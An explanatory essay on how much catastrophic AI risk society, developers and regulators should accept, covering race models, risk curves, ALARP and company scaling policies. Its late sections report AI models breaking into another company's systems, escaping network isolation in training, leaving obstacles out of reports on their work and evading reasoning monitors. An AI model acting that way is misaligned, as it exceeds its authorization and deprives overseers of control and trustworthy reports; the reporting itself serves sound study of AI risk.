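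Judging a risk by its outcome gives strange results when everyone shares the same fate. Suppose the riskier vaccine had a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing for all the children at once. Each child's chances would be unchanged, but there would be a 99.9% chance that nobody died or had a complaint. If we object to risks mainly because they are almost certain to have victims, we would object less to this vaccine, even though it could kill a million children. That is a serious weakness in a theory meant to judge catastrophic risks.

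Judging by prior chances does not settle whose attitude to risk to use. Thoma reports that Scharding argues it would be unworkable to defer to every individual, and proposes instead to accept a public risk if someone with the population's average attitude would accept it. If half the population had the risk function *p*² and the other half √*p*, the average function would value the rare-loss gamble at −0.25 and the rare-gain gamble at about +4. Society would refuse a small chance of disaster and accept a small chance of a windfall, even though both gambles have zero expected benefit. Averaging is workable, but it would expose half the population to a rare-gain gamble they would have refused.

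### Consent and compensation

A patient's consent to a risky operation largely settles whether the surgeon may perform it. But requiring everyone's consent to an AI launch would let one person stop it, however safe it was. Societies allow cars and power stations without unanimous consent, although both kill people who never agreed to them. People accept such risks partly because they benefit from the same practices and can influence the rules.

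Consent to a worldwide risk can probably mean, at most, authorisation by institutions that represent the people in danger. A company's board doesn't represent them, one country's legislature represents only its own citizens, and no institution can obtain the agreement of future generations. Approval by representative institutions also doesn't show that a gamble is wise, since a majority can impose a risk on a minority that gains nothing from it.

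Compensation can also make a risk acceptable, but a gamble with zero expected benefit produces no surplus on average, so the money would have to come from somewhere else. Suppose everyone has a stock of 100, logarithmic utility and an equal share in the rare-loss gamble. Each person would need a payment of about 2.5 to accept the gamble if she kept the payment whatever happened, or about 3.8 if she received it only when the gamble succeeded.

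At Jones's figure of $100,000 a person, paying everyone in the United States to accept a 1% risk of dying would cost more than the country earns in a year. Developers couldn't wait to pay until after the event, because extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid. Compensation that people could spend beforehand might make the gamble fair to them, but a developer who promises only a share of future profits is offering them nothing if the gamble ends in extinction.

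### Ten certain deaths or a small chance of a thousand

Suppose a government must choose between 10 certain deaths among 1,000 people and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will die. The expected number of deaths is 10 either way. Someone who prefers the certain deaths is catastrophe-averse.

One argument for catastrophe aversion is that losing a whole community destroys more than its members' lives, since nobody remains to care for the injured, run the institutions or remember the dead. But if a lottery picks the 10 victims, each person faces a 1% chance of death under either option, so someone who cares only about her own survival has no reason to prefer one.

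The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that a wish to spread risk fairly can even favour the catastrophe. Suppose one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe, and a planner could instead give each an independent 50% chance of death. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but the second arrangement is fairer. It has a 25% chance of no deaths, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. If *u*(*k*) is the value of an outcome with *k* deaths, the planner prefers the fairer arrangement only if

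$$\tfrac{1}{4}u(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(1) + \tfrac{1}{4}u(2) > u(1)$$

or, more simply, *u*(0) + *u*(2) > 2*u*(1). The second death must therefore matter less than the first. The same reasoning applies however many other people are already certain to die, so each further death must matter less than the one before. A planner with such a function prefers a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths to 10 certain ones.

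The theorem is correct, but it assumes that the planner judges outcomes only by the number of deaths. Such a planner can't distinguish 10 victims chosen by lottery from 10 people who were always going to die, although the lottery is much fairer. A planner who values fairness separately can prefer the lottery to both the 10 known victims and the catastrophe. Keeney's result is therefore only a weak reason to abandon catastrophe aversion, though it is a good reason not to express concern for fairness through a death count. In practice, planners can rarely use a lottery that limits the number of victims of a real technology, and reducing one group's exposure may mean spreading the danger to everyone.

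In 2017, Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich reviewed the evidence on whether the public is catastrophe-averse and found more against the idea than for it. People's answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatened 600 people. When the options were described as saving 200 for certain or a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When the same options were described as 400 certain deaths or a two-thirds chance that everyone would die, 78% chose the gamble. The gamble had zero expected benefit in lives under both descriptions. A regulator that wanted to defer to public attitudes would have to decide which answer reflects them.

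Extinction raises a separate issue because it would end all future generations. With 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction and the certain death of 1% of the population both mean 80 million expected deaths, but only the first puts future generations at risk of never existing. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the difference between a war that killed 99% of humanity and one that killed everyone would be much greater than the difference between peace and the war that killed 99%.

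This applies equally to a planner who is risk-neutral about lives, so it isn't risk aversion. If 1,000 people would otherwise live in the future for every person alive today, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 80 billion future lives as well as 80 million present ones. Counting future and present lives equally makes extinction about 1,000 times as bad as the present deaths alone, whereas *p*² only doubles the weight of a 1% risk. Jones's main spending calculation leaves out future lives and treats extinction like ordinary mortality.

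A regulator who counts future people and expects their lives to be good has a reason to refuse a gamble that risks extinction and has zero expected benefit for everyone now alive, even if all of them would accept it. But many people doubt that preventing a life from beginning is a loss comparable to a death, and future lives might be bad.

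## Why a developer may accept a gamble that society would refuse

A launch with zero expected benefit for society can still be a good bet for the company that decides whether to launch. Suppose the rare-loss gamble describes the combined effects on everyone, including the developer. Suppose also that the developer keeps half of any gain and can lose at most 9, because that is all it owns.

| | If the launch succeeds (99%) | If it fails (1%) | Expected value |
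|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | +0.5 | −9 | +0.405 |
| Everyone else | +0.5 | −90 | −0.405 |
| Society | +1 | −99 | 0 |

The developer's expected gain comes entirely from losses that fall on other people. A risk-neutral developer would launch even if the chance of disaster were 5%, although society would then expect to lose 4. A larger disaster would not change the developer's decision, because it would still lose only 9 if society lost 990 instead of 99.

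### Limited liability

Under limited liability, a company's shareholders can lose what they invested but don't have to pay its remaining debts. This lets people back risky businesses without staking their homes. It also contributes to the judgment-proof problem, which the legal scholar Steven Shavell analysed in 1986: someone who can't pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to prevent it. They take on too many risky activities, take too little care and have little reason to buy liability insurance.

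Suppose a safety test would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%. Society should pay up to 0.5 for the test, but the developer would pay less than 0.05, because in a disaster it would lose only its own 9 and its half of the gain.

If the developer had to pay for the whole disaster, its expected value would be 0.495 − 0.99 = −0.495, and it would refuse to launch. But it would also refuse some gambles that society should want, because it would break even only if society's gain rose from 1 to 2. If the developer were instead liable for half the harm, 49.5, to match its half of the gain, its expected value would be 0, the same as society's.

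Compulsory insurance could achieve this even though the developer owns only 9. A fair premium for 49.5 of cover is 0.495, exactly what the developer expects to gain. The premium must depend on the developer's precautions, because an insured developer has little reason to make its system safer if careful and careless companies pay the same. The insurer must also be able to pay claims, so no policy can cover extinction.

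### When a rival will launch anyway

If a rival would launch the same system, refusing no longer protects the developer. The developer would get none of the gain and still have a 1% chance of losing 9, so refusing would be worth −0.09. Launching would still be worth 0.405, which is 0.495 more than refusing.

The difference between launching and letting the rival launch is the same for a conscientious developer. Suppose its founders treat the whole loss of 99 as their own. Launching is then worth −0.495 and letting the rival launch is worth −0.99, so launching is still better by 0.495, because counting the full loss lowers the value of both options by the same amount.

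Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model on this cancellation. Two identical, risk-neutral competitors, such as the United States and China, race to launch artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The leader pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S* that Tan takes to be close to zero. Otherwise both lose *D*. The two payoffs are

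$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

The loss from ruin is the same whether a competitor leads or follows, so it cancels out of the comparison. Leading is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π], however large that loss is. The table gives thresholds for a launch that costs 9, has a 90% chance of being safe and leaves the follower nothing.

| What the launch has to achieve | Minimum *V* if *D* = 900 | Minimum *V* if *D* = 9,000 |
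|---|---|---|
| Be better for the leader than following | 10 | 10 |
| Give the leader a positive expected value | 110 | 1,010 |
| Give both competitors together a positive expected value | 210 | 2,010 |

Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the suicide region. With *V* = 100 and *D* = 900, launching is worth −9 to the leader, but letting the rival launch is worth −90. A worse disaster widens the region without making anyone more cautious.

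The pressure to launch grows if each competitor thinks its own system is safer. If a developer puts its own chance of success at 90% and its rival's at 80%, launching first seems to prevent an expected loss of 90, so by its own estimates it should launch even if the system has no commercial value. Both competitors can reason this way, though at most one can be right that its system is safer.

Tan proposes two ways to close the region. The first is to require collateral before a launch. The developer forfeits it by launching without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster follows, so nobody has to survive a catastrophe to collect it. To match the joint threshold, the collateral must be 2*D*, and Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin. Smaller sums still help; in the example, collateral of 90 raises the launch threshold from 10 to 20. The second is to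 guarantee the follower a share of the prize. With a share of about 48%, neither competitor would launch before the joint threshold of 210.

Tan's cancellation depends on the rival launching at the same moment with the same risk. But safety improves with time in the model, so a refusal that delays the launch should also make it safer, and the size of the disaster then affects the decision again. If the delay reduces the chance of failure from 10% to 8%, with *V* = 100 and *D* = 900, launching is worth −9 and refusing −72, so launching is still better. With *D* = 9,000, launching is worth −819 and refusing −720, so the developer should refuse.

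The delay could be long. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project puts the leading country's advantage at four to eight months and thinks its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A rival may also choose not to launch. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a lagging state is willing to cut corners when it is highly hostile and close behind. If it is less hostile or much less capable, it uses the risky technology only after catching up.

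### More firms and bigger prizes

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, the industry spends more of them on speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Beyond a critical market size, companies keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

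In the model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can also make AGI safer when there are few companies. Restricting computing power could then make AGI less safe. A company that credibly commits to moving slowly gives its rivals a reason to slow down, and a cautious public project can do the same. The model supports each of these policies only under some conditions, and its argument for having fewer companies would have to be weighed against the power those companies would gain.

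Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of AI laboratories' haste comes from the prize and how much from ignoring rivals' losses. Gan models three laboratories racing in the AI Futures Project's example, where development takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on capability research, chosen to maximise the laboratories' joint payoff, would lengthen development to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 4%.

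At the racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 0.083. A laboratory that was impatient and ignored the harm to its rivals, but had no prize to win, would accept that delay for a reduction of only 0.0075, so it would slow down. The prize for finishing first must explain the rest of the speed. Gan attributes 65% of the difference in catastrophe probability to the prize, or 44% if full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%.

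These percentages are less informative than they look, because Gan adjusts the strength of the contest until the model reproduces the assumed 18-month race, and Tan assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. Both models give good reasons to share the prize if winning matters as much as they assume, but neither provides evidence that it does. Gan's common limit also counts only the laboratories' own stakes, so a government that counted everyone's losses might want even slower development.

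One laboratory acting alone reduces the risk much less than the common limit does, because its rivals slow down only partly. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, without limiting its speed, would reduce the risk only from 75% to 54%.

### When rivals can watch each other

People who argue for racing usually treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A developer that ignores this effect will overestimate what it gains by going faster.

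Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Tan by modeling two firms that observe and respond to each other. Each firm can change its speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a constant fraction *g* of the maximum speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

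Fudenberg and Koh compare constant racing with pacing, in which tied firms advance no faster than safety knowledge. Each pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm could gain by being the only one to depart from it. Whether this condition holds depends on the effective hazard λ, the constant rate of disaster that would give racing from the safety threshold the same value as it has under the actual risk.

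| Effective hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing isn't |
| λ between the two limits | Either can be an equilibrium |
| λ above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't |

With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain, because a firm that slows down can save its future profits and can speed up again if its rival doesn't follow. Between these limits, both firms would prefer pacing, but they can still get stuck in a race if each expects the other to keep going.

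Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can build a more capable model internally before its rival finds out, the firm can gain a larger lead by cheating. At intermediate levels of danger, firms will then keep pacing only if the delay before models become public is short enough.

Tan's model fits a final, irreversible launch that gives the winner nearly everything. Fudenberg and Koh's fits an earlier period in which leads grow gradually and a pause can be reversed. Developers may move from the second situation to the first, so the best time to agree on restraint is probably before anyone is close to a decisive launch. A developer that cites a race as its reason to gamble should also show that its rivals would keep going if it visibly slowed down.

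### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning developers can take too many risks even without a race. In 2016, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one member of a group can act for everyone. The most optimistic member then decides and is likely to have overestimated the benefits, as in the optimizer's curse.

Suppose ten developers independently judge a project whose true value is zero, and each is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate it. The chance that at least one thinks it worthwhile is

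$$1 - 0.5^{10} \approx 99.9\%$$

Suppose ten developers judge a harmful project independently, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A society with reason to refuse such projects will therefore rarely be able to if each developer can decide alone. Ten real companies would probably add less risk than this, because they share evidence and make some of the same mistakes, so their judgements are less independent.

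Tan treats a developer's belief that it is safer than its rivals as a version of the curse. But the curse also affects developers who think their systems are equally safe and don't care who launches first.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that group members share their evidence before acting, adjust for the most optimistic person being the one who acts, or defer to the group's decision. A majority vote protects very well against independent errors. If each of ten developers independently has a 10% chance of misjudging a harmful project as good, the chance that six or more do so is about 1 in 7,000. But developers all profit from launches, and a vote among them does not protect against a bias they share.

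A developer could instead demand a margin of safety. Suppose the ten developers' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If each launches only when its estimate is above 1.5, the chance that anyone launches a project worth 0 falls from 99.9% to 50%. A project worth 1 still has a 97% chance of going ahead, since only one of the ten has to approve it.

The same margin is far too cautious if only one developer could carry out the project. That developer would reject a project worth 1 about 69% of the time, compared with 16% if it trusted its estimate. Requiring unanimous approval can also block good projects. If each of ten developers has a 10% chance of misjudging a good project as harmful, there is a 65% chance that at least one will block it. The right amount of deference therefore depends on how many others could act and whether one refusal is enough to stop the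 project.

### When society should be bolder than the developer

A developer can also be too cautious. In 1970, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued that a government can often ignore the risk of a public investment, because it can spread the gains and losses over so many taxpayers that each one's share is tiny. They assumed the investment's results were independent of the rest of the economy.

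A company with logarithmic utility and a stock of 100 would give up 3.6 to avoid the rare-loss gamble. If 1,000 people with 100 each shared the gamble equally, together they would give up only about 0.0005 to avoid it. If the gamble's average result rose from 0 to +1, the company should still refuse it, even though society should want somebody to take it. A company that bears the whole loss but keeps only part of the gain has even more reason to refuse. This is a good argument for public funding of research that might fail expensively without endangering anyone.

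The argument fails for a catastrophe that hits everyone, because adding people no longer shrinks each person's share. If 1,000 people would either all gain 1 each or all lose 99 each, each person would give up 3.6 to avoid the gamble, or about 3,600 in total. Extinction is the extreme case, because each person loses their whole life no matter how many others die.

The independence assumption also fails. A loss of 0.1 is trivial for someone who has 100, but with logarithmic utility it lowers her utility about ten times as much if the same disaster has already cut her stock to 10. A government can reasonably be almost risk-neutral about a failed research grant and still be very cautious about a system that could wreck the whole economy.

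### When households would block a project with net gains

People may also refuse a technology that would make society richer on average, because they expect others to get the money. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models households that can buy shares in listed AI companies but not the private stakes of founders and early investors. In the model, a singularity is a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total consumption by half. In the bad case, it also halves the typical household's share, so the household's consumption falls by 25%.

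Chen's numerical example gives the good version a 70% probability. In that version, the household's share of all consumption rises from 70% to 100%, and its consumption more than doubles. Averaged over both versions, the singularity raises the household's consumption by 72.5%. But with the example's risk aversion of γ = 10, the household considers the singularity as bad as a certain loss of about 14% of its consumption, and it would permanently give up 1% of its consumption to block AI development. If it could also own the private stakes, its consumption would rise by half in both versions and it would let development go ahead.

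AI agents wrote the body of the paper, and Chen warns in the preface that the general veto result is incorrect as written. The result holds only without extinction risk, because the model wrongly gives extinction a higher utility than any life. The numerical example still works if extinction is removed, but it needs strong risk aversion. Even if blocking development were free, the household would want to block it only if its risk aversion, γ, were above about 5, and with logarithmic utility it would welcome the singularity.

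Chen suggests government transfers as a substitute for ownership. In a larger singularity, total consumption would grow tenfold, but the household's would halve without transfers. A 30% tax on AI owners would instead leave the household with about 3.5 times its original consumption, even if 27% of the revenue were wasted.

The households in this model can reasonably refuse the gamble even if total gains exceed total losses, because the winners could compensate the losers but might not. A developer that wants people to accept the gamble because the gains exceed the losses needs to arrange the compensation before the launch, since afterwards the winners may have both the money and the power to keep it.

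## How developers and governments set acceptable risk

Regulators of chemical plants and flood defences have set numerical limits on acceptable risk. Some of these limits treat one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same expected number of deaths. AI developers and the governments that regulate them have mostly avoided such limits and rely instead on tests of what a model can do.

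### Frequency and fatalities

An F–N curve shows how often, per year, an installation can expect an accident that kills at least *n* people. Regulators compare the curve with a limit line. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an engineering textbook, gives the general form

$$F(n) \le \frac{C}{n^{\alpha}}$$

where *C* is the highest acceptable frequency of fatal accidents and α determines how fast the limit falls as accidents get larger. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the line has a slope of −α. A slope of −1 is risk-neutral and a slope of −2 is risk-averse.

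Suppose a regulator accepts an accident that kills 10 people once in 100,000 years. Under a slope of −1, an accident that kills 100 must be ten times rarer, or once in a million years, so expected deaths are 0.0001 a year for both. Under a slope of −2, it must be a hundred times rarer, or once in 10 million years, so its expected deaths must be ten times lower. Replacing a plant that can have the smaller accident with one that has the larger accident once in a million years is a gamble with zero expected benefit in lives, which a slope of −1 allows and a slope of −2 forbids.

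The Netherlands uses a slope of −2 for industrial sites, with *C* set at one in 1,000 a year. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites, extends that limit to other death tolls along a slope of −1.

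| Accident | British line | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more deaths | once in 1,000 years | once in 100,000 years |
| 100 or more deaths | once in 10,000 years | once in 10 million years |

The two lines have different legal force, so the practical difference between them is smaller than the table implies. The British line marks the top of the tolerable range, and HSE's policy was not to enforce improvements based on large-accident risk alone. Dutch authorities use their line as a reference and must justify accepting any site, whether or not it exceeds the line.

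A slope of −1 also puts no ceiling on expected deaths, which matters for a technology whose worst accident nobody can bound. If a site's curve lies exactly on the British line, each tenfold increase in the largest possible accident adds about 0.023 expected deaths a year. If it lies on the Dutch line, expected deaths stay below 0.0017 a year, however large the largest possible accident is.

A Dutch committee on flood defences built risk aversion into a different formula. It limits the expected number of deaths a year plus three times the standard deviation. An installation with a 1% yearly chance of killing one person scores about 0.31, and one with a 0.01% chance of killing 100 scores about 3.0, although both have 0.01 expected deaths. (TU Delft's printed standard deviations are slightly too low for the second installation and ten times too low for the first.)

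HSE, by contrast, has moved away from formulas that give large accidents extra weight. It notes in its guidance that researchers have questioned these formulas, and it tells inspectors to rely on expected deaths instead. This fits the evidence, which only weakly suggests that the public is catastrophe-averse.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British regulators also use a rule that does not require them to give large accidents extra weight. A 1974 law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive treats this as the same test as keeping risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). It divides risks to individuals into three bands. Employers must reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. For a broadly acceptable risk, they usually need only follow established good practice. Between the two, they must adopt every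 further safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

HSE's guidance, since withdrawn although the legal duty remains, explains the comparison. Suppose a safeguard would prevent an average of 0.1 deaths a year for 20 years, or two deaths in all. At HSE's 2008 value of £1.65 million per death prevented, the benefit is £3.3 million. The operator must pay for the safeguard if it costs no more than that. If the risk is near the intolerable band, the operator might have to pay up to ten times as much, £33 million, though HSE concedes that it doesn't know exactly how the multiple should rise with risk.

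ALARP can therefore be much stricter than cost-benefit analysis while remaining neutral between one large accident and many small ones. In the rare-loss gamble, society gains 0.5 from the safety test that halves the chance of disaster, but ALARP with a multiple of ten would require the developer to pay up to 5 for it. That is more than a successful launch is worth, so a developer facing that price would give up the launch.

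The rule compares the cost of each safeguard with the risk it removes. An engineer can often estimate both, and nobody has to estimate the total benefit of the chemical industry or of AI. But the rule depends on having safeguards that work, and few are known for some dangers from advanced AI.

### The companies' own rules

Anthropic's policy has changed from a promise to cap risk into a promise to explain it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect in February. The July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would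 set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, the company must explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why. It may also argue that its models add relatively little to the risk that other developers' models create anyway. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on that argument, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model's risk is significant in absolute terms, even if it is a small share of the total.

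These safeguards are sensible because this kind of argument is weak. If three companies each create a 1% risk, each can truthfully say that stopping alone would still leave a risk of about 2%. All three could go ahead on that basis, even if each thought the combined risk was far too high.

The policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but this duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and Anthropic must match them. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company's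 separate goals for improving safety are not hard commitments.

OpenAI's rule is closer to a cap on risk, though the cap is stated in words rather than as a number. Its *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a High threshold of dangerous capability until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. At a higher threshold, Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. An internal group recommends what is sufficient, and the company's leaders decide, with oversight from a board committee. The April 2025 version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

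| Rule | Does it weigh benefits? | Does it cap risk? | Does it compare with rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch F–N line | Left to the authority | Yes, as a numerical reference | No |
| British ALARP | It weighs the cost of each safeguard | Yes, for risks to individuals | No |
| Anthropic's policy | Yes | In words, in two situations | Yes |
| OpenAI's framework | Not in the threshold test | In words | As a reason to adjust safeguards |

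Both companies use capability thresholds where an older industry would use a probability. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for common chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use them. The company's threshold for automated research includes doubling the pace of AI progress. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers commonly commit to halting development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards for it are in place.

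A model's capabilities are easier to test than the probability that it will cause harm, but they are only one part of the risk. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network on all 12 attempts (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). These results suggest a true success rate above about 78%, at 95% confidence, but only in that simulation, where a setup error started the model further inside the network than AISI intended. A real attacker would also have to get around OpenAI's safeguards, gain a first foothold and outpace any human defenders, and nobody has measured how often attackers would manage all three.

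### Laws that define the harm but not the probability

In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must write down criteria for accepting each systemic risk, apply them with a safety margin, and go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The criteria must refer to a model's capabilities and may include estimates of risk. Each company must set a limit but can choose what it is, so cautious and bold companies could both comply.

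American state laws are more specific about the size of a catastrophe. California's frontier AI law covers, among other things, incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. HSE's criterion uses nearly the same number of victims but attaches a frequency to it, which California's law doesn't do. The law instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

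New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would also have forbidden releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Courts would have had to decide whether a risk was unreasonable by weighing the danger against the benefits and the cost of precautions.

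OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets the Californian and European requirements. OpenAI keeps this document separate from its Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on how much computing power a model used in training. Several definitions of catastrophe can therefore apply to a single release without any legal limit on how probable a catastrophe may be.

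If regulators don't specify acceptable risk in advance, courts may end up judging it after the event. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general alleged 80 incidents showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. A lawsuit can deter carelessness, but it can't set acceptable risk for a disaster so severe that no courts would remain.

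### Releases and pauses in 2026

OpenAI's decisions in the second half of 2026 show how such rules work under pressure. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named two signs of growing risk: that incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Miranda (2026) reported in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* that the company had stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks.

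In September OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was Critical for cybersecurity but still released it, with limits on who could use its strongest cyber abilities. Expert testers had used the model to find unknown flaws in a browser and the core of an operating system and to build working attacks, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). The release was consistent with OpenAI's framework, which requires certain safeguards for a Critical model but does not prohibit its release. OpenAI decides whether those safeguards are sufficient.

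A second pause followed within weeks. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to get around its network isolation, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company later resumed training without live internet access. OpenAI was responding to an actual containment failure, which is far better evidence than a forecast, but waiting for such evidence works only if the first failure is survivable.

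OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months later, so in this case the option to wait required only a short delay.

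The replacement also reached the Critical threshold. In one internal test it ran attack code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by tightening the restrictions and admitted that this hampers some legitimate security research. In effect, OpenAI gave up some of the benefit to reduce the risk, much as ALARP would require.

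The new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave obstacles out of its reports on its work. It may still have been better in this respect than the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, since the published comparison is with the older model. But an outsider can't tell from the stated reasons what standard GPT-6.1 Astra failed and the new model met. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, which slows releases but gives it more confidence. It doesn't express that confidence as a probability.

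Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). In September its chief executive, Amodei, had called for the industry to pace its progress. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among developers, and international cooperation. Of these, Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Its own policy similarly separates what it will do unilaterally from what it will do only if rivals do too.

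OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment on evaluators. In November the company gave four outside organisations access to some unreleased models, training data and internal records. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they give less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. One of the four, Apollo Research, may publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence. Outside assessors with good access could test a company's claim that its safeguards are sufficient, but someone still has to decide what counts as sufficient.

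OpenAI proposed an answer a few weeks later. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers could raise these limits as safety techniques improve. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* adds that the thresholds would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

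The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI had already reported a substantial decline in how well monitors could follow GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes the company's finding that the next model was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests. Depending on how strict OpenAI made the threshold, it might have stopped both releases or neither.

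### How much risk would people accept?

Surveys about AI catastrophe, such as the 2023 survey of AI researchers, measure how likely people think a catastrophe is, not how much risk they would accept. Someone who puts the chance at 10% might think the risk worth taking, while someone who puts it at 0.1% might think it outrageous.

Late in 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. Scher and colleagues cite it in support of their treaty. The signatories chose to sign, so they aren't a representative sample of the public. The statement requires agreement among scientists but doesn't specify a probability.

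Dutch engineers tried to infer acceptable risk from the risks people already tolerate. TU Delft describes a scale, based on accident statistics, in which the acceptable yearly chance of death depends on whether people choose the activity and benefit from it.

| Activity | Yearly chance of death |
|---|---|
| Mountain climbing: voluntary, direct benefit | 1 in 100 |
| Driving a car: neutral, direct benefit | 1 in 10,000 |
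| Living with flood risk: involuntary, some benefit | 1 in 100,000 |
| Living near a factory: involuntary, no benefit | 1 in 1 million |

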